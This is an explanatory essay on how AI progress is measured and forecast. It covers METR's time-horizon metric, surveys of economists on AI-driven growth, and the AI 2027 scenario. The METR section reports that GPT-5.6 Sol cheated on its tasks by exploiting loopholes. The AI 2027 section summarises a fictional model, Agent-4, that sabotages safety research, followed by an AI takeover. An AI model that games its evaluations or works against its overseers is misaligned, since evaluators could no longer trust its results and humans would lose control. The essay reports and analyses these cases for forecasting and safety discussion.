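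According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the time horizon of OpenAI's models rose from about 4 minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024. Most of that rise falls in the flat part of the scale. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, AI systems improved less in those years than the chart suggests, and their later gains are more impressive by comparison.

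Witkin also objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people, its own peers. METR says that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which its published data can't rule out.

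### How fast the horizon doubles

The doubling time is sturdier than any single horizon, but it depends heavily on which models and tasks go into it:

| Data | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| **Original tasks, models from 2019 to early 2025** | 207 days |
| **Original tasks, 2024 models only** | 143 days |
| **Enlarged set of tasks, models since 2023** | 131 days |
| **Enlarged set of tasks, models since 2024** | 89 days |
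| **Update of November 2026** | About 3.6 months, or 110 days |

The enlarged task set dates from January 2026. METR (2026) used it to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of its 33 models, leaving out those that companies had withdrawn or that were far from the frontier. In March, METR corrected a calculation error that had made recent horizons too long by up to a fifth, so the 89-day doubling time is probably a little too short.

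Opus 4.5's time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have to double about 5.1 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. A model would reach that point in October 2028 if each doubling takes 207 days, and in February 2027 if it takes 89. Two forecasters who use the same chart can therefore differ by 20 months just because they start the trend in different years.

### When a model outgrows the tasks

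To find where a model's curve crosses 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model usually fails. By 2026 METR was running out of such tasks. After the March correction, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, but Lee notes that the plausible range ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

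GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June. It broke the rules of the tasks, or exploited loopholes in them, more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way, as METR (2026) reported in a post that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve. The size of the horizon then depended on how METR counted those runs. R&D World gives the three results:

| How METR counts the cheating runs | Sol's 50% horizon |
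|---|---|
| **As failures, METR's usual rule** | 11.3 hours |
| **Left out** | 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400 |
| **As successes** | Over 270 hours |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that excluding the cheating runs removed data on some of the most informative tasks. The middle estimate is therefore very uncertain, with an upper end of more than five working years. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

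People could agree on how often Sol cheated and still have good reasons to pick different rows as its "real" horizon. A firm that wants a working program would count a trick that fools the marking software as a failure. A security scholar might look first at the cheating itself, since a system that finds loopholes in a test may also find them in a bank's website. One combined number hides what the scholar most needs to know.

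METR's next update, on 20 November 2026, added much longer tasks and some that cannot be marked automatically. It is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

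The results on tasks that need judgement were much weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results support the critics' claim that automatic marking overstated the models' abilities, although both exercises are very different from ordinary office work.

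### Whose hours?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for the company's own agents on real research tasks, sorted by how many hours a person would need. In October, agents completed 46% of the tasks estimated at two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, at 79% for jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% for those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

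Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data prove METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He adds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two October figures gives a rough 50% time horizon of a little over two hours. Astra's horizon on METR's tasks is about 40 hours, or about 18 times as long.

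Some of this gap may exist because OpenAI and METR mean different things by "hour". Kwa and colleagues asked contractors to fix issues in METR's own software and found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR bases its task lengths on people who, like these contractors, are new to the project. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, two of its hours could equal 10 to 40 of METR's, and at the top of that range the gap would disappear. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because METR's experiment was small and OpenAI's work is surely messier than a test. But if it explains part of the gap, Naam and METR are disagreeing partly about what "hour" means, as Fozzy and Guido did about "billion".

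The growth rates are closer than the levels. The same calculation for March gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes, so the 50% horizon of OpenAI's agents doubled roughly every five months. This doesn't contradict Naam, who was looking at the 80% horizon. The success rate fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, so the 50% horizon could grow a lot while the 80% horizon hardly changed.

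METR has tried to avoid the problem of hours by measuring in money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI system achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI system is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested the measure on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed, and six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. An economist can use these figures without converting hours into wages, but METR calls its estimate of the human cost very uncertain, and that estimate applies to only one contest.

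Human working time has some of the strengths of the electron experiments, because critics and evaluators accept the same records of how long people took and how often models passed. Nguyen, Fithian and ErnestScribbler all used these records to check METR's results. People who test AI systems treat the horizon as a measurement whose errors they can debate and reduce.

Once the time horizon leaves that group, it works more like one of the deliverables that Collins and colleagues describe. Each user takes the same number and adds a conversion that METR hasn't measured. The AI Futures Project has to decide how many hours an automated coder needs. Security scholars have to estimate how much defenders' reactions hinder an attacker, and economists how much of a job consists of tidy tasks and what it costs to check the results. Two people can agree that Astra's horizon is 40 hours and still expect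 very different things, because neither has to state the conversion. Einstein and Lorentz each predicted from his own theory what Kaufmann should measure, but few users of the horizon have said what reading would prove them wrong.

METR or OpenAI could work out how to convert newcomers' hours into experienced staff's hours by timing both groups on the same sample of real tasks. METR did this in a small experiment with contractors and maintainers on a handful of issues in its own code. A larger version would show how much of the gap that Naam found comes from AI and how much from the choice of humans for comparison.

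## Economists and AI researchers on economic growth

Forecasters who accept the same time horizon can still disagree about economic growth. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth over the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year, after ten years it would be 1% larger than without AI under the lowest forecast and 13 times as large under the highest.

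### What the forecasts measure

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2025) lists fourteen forecasts and their assumptions. Some come from academic papers by Acemoglu, by Aghion and Bunel, and by Korinek and Suh. Others come from Goldman Sachs and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a policy research group at the University of Pennsylvania. The highest comes from GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy.

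| Forecast | Yearly figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| **Acemoglu (2024)** | 0.07% | Addition to US total factor productivity over ten years |
| **Penn Wharton (2025)** | 0.15% | Addition to US output up to 2035 |
| **Aghion and Bunel (2024)** | 0.68–1.3% | Addition to productivity over ten years, by two methods |
| **Goldman Sachs (2023)** | 1.5% | Addition to US output per worker, over the ten years after firms widely adopt AI |
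| **Korinek and Suh (2024)** | 18% | Total growth if machines can do all work within 20 years |
| **GATE (2025)** | 30% | Total growth of world output by 2035 |

Cunningham puts all these figures in one column, "annual excess growth", but they measure different things. Total factor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. It can rise slowly while output rises fast, for instance when companies build many data centres. The two highest figures are total growth rates, and the others are additions to ordinary growth.

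Some of the researchers weren't making predictions. Korinek and Suh worked out what would follow if machines learned to do everything. Cunningham reports that Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years, and that the model is meant for qualitative insight. The 0.1% and 30% figures therefore differ partly because the first is a prediction and the second comes from a thought experiment.

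Acemoglu starts from estimates that AI could affect 20% of the tasks Americans do at work and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating a task saves 27% of its labour cost on average, so the total saving is about 1.2% of labour costs. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, Acemoglu estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.71% over ten years. Aghion and Bunel put their own reading of the research into the same kind of formula and got 0.68% a year, nearly ten times as much. They share Acemoglu's economics but disagree with him about how much AI can do and how profitably.

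### Why a few slow tasks hold back the rest

Many economists expect modest growth because of bottlenecks, also called weak links. A hospital whose software reads scans instantly still needs people to move patients, so it can't treat many more of them.

A small model gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose an economy's output depends on 100 equally important tasks, each with the same number of workers. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At zero, the tasks are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. At one or above, an unlimited supply of some tasks is enough for unlimited output. If the elasticity is 0.5, output has a simple formula:

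**output = 1 ÷ (the average of 1/x over all tasks)**

The amount of each task that gets done, x, starts at 1. If AI does 30 of the 100 tasks without limit and at no cost, 1/x drops to zero for those 30. The average of 1/x then falls from 1 to 0.7, and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.7 = 1.43, a gain of 43%. Average speed works the same way, since a traveller who crosses 30% of a route in no time still needs 70% of the original time for the rest.

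The 43% figure holds if the workers whose tasks AI takes over do nothing else. If they all move to the remaining 70 tasks, each of those tasks gets 1.43 times as many workers, and output roughly doubles.

| Share of tasks AI does at no cost | Output if displaced workers do nothing else | Output if they move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **30%** | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| **50%** | 2 times | 4 times |
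| **70%** | 3.3 times | 11 times |
| **90%** | 10 times | 100 times |

These are one-off gains, so how much they add to annual growth depends on how long they take. If AI takes ten years to reach 30% of tasks, it adds 3.6% a year, or 7.4% if the workers move. If it takes thirty years, it adds 1.2%, or 2.4% if they move.

The same effect slows growth in GATE. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth may exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, but growth above 30% requires automating roughly 50–70% of them. The timing depends on how strongly tasks hold one another back, which Epoch AI calls the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who studied why services that don't become more productive take up a growing share of spending.

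In the small model, if 30% of tasks are already automated, growth of 20% would require AI to take over about another 12% of all tasks within one year, or 6% if displaced workers move. In GATE, the same growth presumably requires less new automation, because the model also allows for enormous investment in chips.

### What AI researchers reply

AI researchers usually reply that AI will automate the remaining tasks too. As the table shows, going from 70% to 90% automation adds far more output than going from zero to 30%, so the last tasks matter most. Once AI can do every task, human work no longer limits output.

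They also expect AI to do research, which would help it take over other tasks faster. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe Trammell and Korinek's review of growth models in which AI automates both production and research. In these models, more output pays for more machines, the machines produce more ideas, and growth keeps speeding up. Erdil and Besiroglu think there is about an even chance of explosive growth by 2100 if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. They accept that regulation or physical limits could prevent such growth.

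Economists can also apply the bottleneck argument to research, because a laboratory that uses AI to design experiments still has to run them. If research followed the small model and AI did 30% of its tasks, discoveries would come 43% faster. But many economists accept the mechanism. Aghion and Bunel think AI's gains will probably fade unless it also automates the production of ideas. So the two sides seem to differ mainly about how many tasks AI will be able to do, and when.

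Cunningham reached that conclusion in October 2025. In a passage that Karger and colleagues quote, he writes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". He thinks the forecasters differ much more over how fast AI's abilities will grow than over its present effect on the economy, how fast firms adopt it, or how well its services replace human ones. The published forecasts fit this, since Acemoglu expects AI to take over 4.6% of tasks in a decade, while in GATE it eventually takes over all of them.

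### A survey to test the diagnosis

Karger and colleagues designed a survey that could separate the two kinds of disagreement, and came to the opposite conclusion. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and they paid experts $100 an hour. Only about 3% of the experts they invited finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but giving more weight to the underrepresented groups changed the results little.

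Each person forecast growth overall, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave open whether anyone uses it. AI counts as able to do something only if it is as reliable as a professional and costs no more than the professional's salary.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Freelance software jobs** | AI handles about half of those that take a person a day | AI handles nearly all that take up to five days | No human freelancer outperforms AI |
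| **Research** | AI reviews the literature like a capable PhD student | AI laboratories with human assistants improve solar cells | AI does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| **Home robots** | They load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly | They match people's speed in any American home | They work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| **Economists' average probability** | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

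The forecasts of yearly growth were close to one another and to the recent past:

| Median forecast | 2025–2029, overall | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, overall | 2045–2049, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Economists** | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| **AI experts** | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| **Superforecasters** | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| **Public** | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

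Most government and private growth forecasts for 2025–2029 are around 2%, so even the cautious economists were more optimistic than most forecasters. But no group's median came near the 30% growth that some writers associate with transformative AI. The economists expected the rapid scenario to reduce the share of adults who work or look for work from 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million jobs, to AI.

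Economists most often explained their modest forecasts by pointing to the decades that electricity, cars and personal computers took to raise productivity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, adds that power plants, data centres and robotic factories take many years to build.

### How the decomposition works

Karger and colleagues used the answers to calculate how much of the spread in forecasts comes from each kind of disagreement:

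1. They fitted a bell curve to each person's low, middle and high forecasts of growth, once for the overall forecast and once for the rapid scenario.
2. They deduced what the person must expect if progress isn't rapid. Someone who gives the rapid scenario a 10% chance, and expects growth of 3.5% in that scenario and 2.5% overall, must expect about 2.4% otherwise.
3. They pooled the curves and split the total variance, a measure of spread, into four parts.

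The table shows the result for economists' forecasts of growth in 2025–2029. Y is growth, R is the scenario (rapid or not), and I is the individual forecaster. E is an average and V is a variance.

| Where the variance comes from | In symbols | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario** | E[V(Y given R, I)] | 78.7% |
| **Differences between economists within a scenario** | E[V(E[Y given R, I] given R)] | 16.1% |
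| **Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen** | E[V(E[Y given R] given I)] | 4.9% |
| **Differences between economists about which scenario will happen** | V(E[E[Y given R] given I]) | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty. Of the part that comes from disagreement, 16.1 points reflect different views about growth within a scenario and only 0.3 reflect different views about how likely the rapid scenario is. For 2045–2049, the figures are 19.4 and 0.3. The researchers conclude that experts disagree mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy.

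The researchers excluded some people's answers because they were inconsistent and implied a negative variance. According to the paper's appendix, this removed 7% of the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 and 16% of those for 2050. The main text gives higher figures.

Disagreement about AI's progress accounts for only 0.3% of the variance partly because economists expect even rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth on average. The 0.3% comes from multiplying the square of that difference by how much economists' probabilities for the rapid scenario vary. If they expected rapid progress to add ten points, the same spread of probabilities would contribute a hundred times as much variance. That would be about 30% of the present total, or nearly twice what their differences within scenarios contribute.

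The method can also produce Cunningham's answer. In an invented example from Karger and colleagues, two forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% in the rapid scenario and about 2% otherwise. Their disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounts for 11% of the variance, and their disagreement about growth within scenarios accounts for 3%.

### Did everyone picture the same AI?

The decomposition works only if everyone imagines the same AI when they read "rapid". If one economist pictures robots in every home and another pictures better office software, their forecasts will differ for that reason, but the method will count this as a difference about the economy. Boundary objects can work despite such differences, as the museum's specimens did, but a calculation that depends on one shared meaning can't.

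Karger and colleagues acknowledge the problem but think its effect was small. In the written explanations, most people who departed from the scenario did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This shared assumption adds little disagreement, but it lowers the forecasts. In a bottleneck model, physical tasks that robots can't do keep growth modest, so these people had put back an obstacle that the rapid scenario removes.

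The dates cause more trouble. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, but the first growth forecast covers the five years up to the beginning of 2030. Respondents had to imagine for themselves how much of the progress would arrive in time to matter. For 2045–2049 they had to imagine fifteen further years of development, and the paper's sample explanations show that they did so very differently:

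- An economist who forecast 4% growth by 2030 expected AI to reach the rapid level by 2050 in all three scenarios.
- Another expected a substantial chance of an AI "takeoff" between 2030 and 2050 whichever scenario came first.
- A third thought AI would level off somewhere, and that its state in 2030 had very little bearing on its state in 2050.
- A superforecaster expected AI to do practically any task cheaply by 2050, and forecast growth of 10.4% if progress was rapid.

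These people disagree about AI, but the decomposition includes their differences within the rapid scenario in the 19.4% it attributes to disagreement about economic effects. A language model chose the published explanations for their quality, so they show that people interpreted the scenario differently but not how often. The finding for 2045–2049 is therefore much less secure than the one for 2025–2029, where the explanations focus more on how slowly firms adopt new technology.

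The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts some disagreement about AI's progress as disagreement within a scenario. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow scenario was. A quarter of them gave it 17% or less and another quarter 60% or more. Karger and colleagues don't estimate the effect of merging the two, but their figures allow a rough calculation. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario and 2.6% in the moderate one. That gap would shift only 1 to 2 of the 16.1 points, too few to change their conclusion for 2025–2029.

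The merged scenario also accounts for about two-thirds of the 16.1 points, so most of the measured disagreement isn't about "highly capable" AI. The variance between economists was roughly three times as large when they assumed rapid progress, but they thought such progress unlikely, so that scenario gets less weight in the calculation.

Finally, the survey showed respondents how an earlier panel had divided its probabilities among the scenarios (30% slow, 48% moderate and 22% rapid). Seeing those numbers may have made their answers more alike and so reduced the measured disagreement about AI. The survey also showed past growth rates, which Karger and colleagues think may have kept the growth forecasts close to those rates. Only a new survey that left out both could show which effect was larger.

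### Whether the two diagnoses conflict

Cunningham tried to explain why published forecasts range from 0.07% to 30%. Karger and colleagues tried to explain a much narrower spread, in which the middle half of economists expected between 2% and 3%. They acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. Each diagnosis could be right about the forecasts it covers.

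If forecasters disagree only about AI, their growth forecasts should converge when they all assume the same AI progress. The economists' forecasts instead moved further apart under rapid progress, with the middle half expecting growth between 2.9% and 4.5% in 2025–2029. A later panel, in February 2026, thought rapid progress more likely than the survey's respondents had, but its growth forecasts were almost the same. The comparison is loose because different people took part, but the similarity is hard to explain if beliefs about AI drive the forecasts.

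Some of the conflict is verbal, because adoption could be counted as a question about AI or about economics. Cunningham and the survey both treat it as separate from what AI can do. But in the rapid scenario AI agents manage a film studio as well as competent chief executives would, and an AI researcher might say that such a system could also reorganise a firm to make use of itself. On that view, slow adoption is a sign that AI isn't yet very capable. If the two sides stopped using the words "capability" and "economics", they would have to forecast what share of tasks firms will have handed to AI by a given year, and how much output will rise as a result.

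Neither Cunningham nor Karger and colleagues apply this test, but the survey included a question that comes close. Respondents forecast what share of American working hours generative AI would assist, which was about 3% in 2024. For 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist said 62% and the median AI expert 60%, yet the AI experts expect growth of 5.3% and the economists 3.5%. Superforecasters expect AI to assist only 33% of hours but still forecast faster growth than the economists do.

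This supports Karger and colleagues better than the decomposition does, because people can largely agree about how much workers will use AI and still disagree about what it adds. But an assisted hour could be one in which a worker asked a chatbot a single question or an AI agent did the whole job, so the groups may have pictured different kinds of help. A question about tasks that firms hand over completely to AI would be less open to different readings.

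## AI 2027 as a scenario for forecasters and policymakers

The economists in the growth survey had to imagine rapid AI progress from a short description, and they filled in the missing details differently. A scenario narrative leaves fewer details to fill in, because it tells a dated story of one possible future for readers outside the field that produced it. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, tells such a story, in places month by month. Forecasters can treat it as one of many paths to which they assign some probability. Politicians and journalists have often read it as a warning, or as a prediction that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027.

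### A story with calculations behind it

Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, wrote AI 2027 with the forecaster Eli Lifland and the AI safety researcher Thomas Larsen. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, estimated computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and technical work.

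AI 2027 begins in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses its AI systems to speed up AI research. In early 2027 China steals the weights of OpenBrain's best model, which puts the company's Chinese competitor close behind. Each generation of AI then helps build a better one. Safety researchers find signs that the newest system, Agent-4, is sabotaging their work, and in October someone leaks their memo to the New York Times. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

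The scenario then splits into two endings. If the committee continues the race, AI far surpasses people at every mental task by the end of 2027, spends two years building robots and factories, and kills almost everyone with a biological weapon in 2030. If the committee slows down for a few months and switches to a safer method, people keep control, but a small group ends up with most of the power.

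Readers of AI 2027 can open boxes beside the text for a more exact version. In early 2026, for example, OpenBrain's algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. According to the box, this means the company makes as much progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The figure covers only better training methods, which account for about half of AI progress. The rest comes from more computing power, so AI as a whole would improve about 25% faster. Star thought this movement between a loose version and a precise one was essential to a boundary object.

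The story and the longer supplements are less closely connected than this suggests. In the podcast interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland said that the team made its forecasts of computing power early and put them straight into the story. The forecasts of when AI would automate coding, and how fast it would improve afterwards, came later and mostly explained reasoning already in the draft. Moving superhuman AI to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the team kept the date.

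### The year in the title

By the time the story came out, 2027 was earlier than the central estimate of either Kokotajlo or Lifland. A forecaster's median for AGI is the date by which they give it an even chance of having arrived. The history of both men's medians appears in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*:

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
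|---|---|---|
| **January 2024, first draft** | 2027 | 2038 |
| **April 2025, publication** | 2028 | 2031 |
| **Summer 2025** | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| **January 2026** | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Lifland wrote most of the first draft, but the date came from Kokotajlo. The story was nearly finished when Kokotajlo changed his mind in early 2025.

The team defends 2027 as its modal year, the year it considered most likely. The mode can fall well before the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 16% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 6% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but there is an 84% chance that AGI doesn't arrive then. The cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2030, so a story set in the modal year is a plausible fast case.

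The wording encouraged a stronger reading. The introduction to *AI 2027* calls the scenario the team's "best guess" and gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", although it also calls the story one of many possible futures. A later box describes AI progress during 2027 as "roughly our median guess". That phrase seems to refer to how fast AI would improve once it could do most of a research engineer's job, but a reader could easily take it as a guess about the year this would happen. The team added a note about the modal year on 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

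The supplements had a similar problem. Two versions of the timelines model gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder. This is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder in the project's later forecasts. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he thought the model might be missing something. The team publicised a chart of the model's output because it didn't have time to make one showing its overall views. Lifland later said this may have been a mistake.

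### Who read it, and as what

Over a million people, including US vice president JD Vance, read the scenario in its first few weeks, according to Rodriguez's summary of a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. Axios' *First look* (2026) also reports that Vance read it. tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, a Croatian news article that draws on the Washington Post, adds that he said it worried him. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* relays a more cautious report from the Guardian, that Vance seemed to be referring to the scenario when he talked about an AI arms race with China in a May 2025 interview.

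Officials can draw opposite lessons from the race in AI 2027. In the scenario, fear of China leads the company to keep using a system that its own researchers distrust, so one reader might conclude that the United States and China should agree to slow down, while another might conclude that America has to stay ahead. After Vance's remarks, people argued over which lesson he had drawn, and some were pleased that a vice president had mentioned a pause at all.

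According to Marcus in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, felt misled when Kokotajlo moved his estimates back. Marcus had called the scenario a work of fiction from the start. The word "postponed" in his title implies a schedule, but the scenario's authors deny having announced one.

Journalists used the word "forecast" early on. The headline of The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) does so, although the column itself calls AI 2027 a detailed fictional scenario. Ross Douthat, who interviewed Kokotajlo, introduced it as a "dramatic forecast". When the team released a new model in the following winter, several newspapers reported a delay, and AI Futures Project listed what it considered their mistakes:

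| Outlet | Implied that the authors were sure of 2027 | Compared the old modal year with the new model's output | Presented Lifland's numbers as Kokotajlo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The Guardian** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Daily Mirror** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **The Independent** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Washington Post** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Inc.** | Yes | No | No |

The project picked these articles because it objected to them, so the table can't show how often the press gets the scenario wrong. At least one article, *AI 2027* in the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin, correctly explains that the scenario was not intended as a certain prediction and that the project's medians were later than 2027. The project admits that it did not report its old medians prominently.

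The mistakes made the delay look much longer. The story has superintelligence arriving in December 2027, and newspapers reported a new forecast of 2034, so subtracting one from the other gives about seven years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026. These two figures use different milestones as well as different statistics.

Chalmers's method helps here because, without the words "forecast", "fiction" and "postponed", Marcus and Kokotajlo would have to give the chance that AI outperforms the best human experts by a certain date. In early 2026 Kokotajlo still put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 at about 20%, as Lifland recalled in the interview with Filan. Krishnan could have planned around a number like that in 2025 and would have had less reason to feel misled when the median moved.

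For participants in the tabletop exercises, the scenario was arguably a boundary object. Specialists in policy and in machine learning needed a common sequence of events to work on, and each group could correct the part it knew. But newspaper readers had no joint task with the authors. The team invited outsiders to write their own versions, with thousands of dollars in prizes, but Lifland was disappointed by how little good work of this kind followed.

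### What a story can do that a probability can't

Sarma and colleagues point out that a forecast giving an event a 20% chance gives an official little idea of whether a policy would change that chance. They recommend combining scenario planning with forecasts that are conditional on what governments do. AI 2027 includes some of the links between choices and outcomes that an official would need. In the scenario, the theft of OpenBrain's model weights cuts its lead to two months, which makes a pause look too risky. An official can infer that better security in 2026 might make it easier to pause in 2027.

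Writing a story also forces people to check whether their plans are workable. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that many plans fail when someone works through what carrying them out would involve, and he thinks people who expect to muddle through should have to describe how. His own team tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took much longer than two or three months, but could not make the international politics believable. The team could not have learned this from a probability. A group with more diplomats might have found a way, so the failure doesn't show that a long slowdown is impossible.

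Concrete claims are also easier to check afterwards. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo wrote a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

The main argument against stories comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They found that people often judge a detailed account to be more likely than a vaguer one that contains it, although adding detail can never make an account more likely. In one of their experiments, one group of forecasters gave a higher probability to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between Washington and Moscow than another group gave to the break alone. The invasion made the break easier to imagine by supplying a reason for it.

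AI 2027 has many such details. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10–20% chance to the particular goals the AI ends up with in the story. If the date has a 16% chance, as in the example above, and the goals have a 15% chance, the chance of both is about 2.4%, assuming neither affects the other. Including the theft, the leak and the committee lowers it further. The team knew this and wrote two endings partly to avoid appearing too confident in one.

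Lifland also describes the opposite problem. If there is a 3% chance each month of something very strange happening, a writer who always picks the likeliest outcome will never include anything strange, even though the chance of at least one such event over five years is 84%. The resulting story would have far too few surprises, and Lifland thinks the team probably should have included more. Each surprising event in a story can be improbable even if the total amount of surprise is about right.

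### The timelines model and its critics

The supplement on timelines extended the trend in task time horizons until AI could take over coding. It gave a good deal of weight to the possibility that each doubling would take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, ten doublings take 26 months and twenty take 35. An AI system that starts ten doublings further behind, with a time horizon about a thousand times shorter, would therefore reach the same level only nine months later, compared with 40 months later if every doubling took four months.

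Peter Johnson, an early critic, objected that the model's answer hardly depended on how long a task AI could already do. Lifland replied that the medians in Johnson's graph ranged from 2027 to 2035, and that he considered these very different results. But he agreed that the most likely year was around 2027 or 2028 in every case. That weakens the case for the title AI 2027, because the most likely year was the part of the model's output that changed least with evidence about current AI.

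A pseudonymous blogger, titotal, then published a long critique of the model's structure and presentation. Kokotajlo and Lifland accepted that it had found some mistakes, promised to fix most of them and offered titotal $500. They kept their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of corrections to the model. He told Filan that he agreed with some of the technical points but shared almost none of titotal's doubts about whether this kind of work is worth doing.

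The two sides were partly defending different claims. Most errors in a model would not undermine a conclusion as modest as "a serious possibility", but for the same reason the model adds little support to it. Supporting a median of 2028 would take a much better model.

### How the story is holding up

The AI Futures Project compared AI 2027 with events and judged that AI progressed in 2025 at about 65% of the pace in the story. By mid-2026 its estimates were between 70% and 90%. In the story, superintelligence arrives 32 months after publication. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months, until about May 2029, and at 90% it would take 36 months, until about April 2028.

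These dates are based on a constant pace, whereas in the story AI research keeps accelerating. The grades also cover the least controversial part of the scenario. The team describes its forecasts through 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because they mostly extend existing trends. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system would secretly work against its developers in 2027.

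In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, his statement to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September, Kokotajlo (2026) gave a probability instead of a story. He guessed that AI companies had about a 50% chance of automating the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028. He also cited evidence that senators could check, including the Hugging Face attack. He asked the government to redirect computing power away from automating AI research, and suggested that the share of compute companies use for AI research might fall from around half to 10%. He said that if companies really slowed down, the trend towards automated research would visibly bend.

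### From a prediction to a plan

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after years of work on safety. AI companies make everything public except their models' weights. In their summary of another interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox say that the economy would still roughly double every year.

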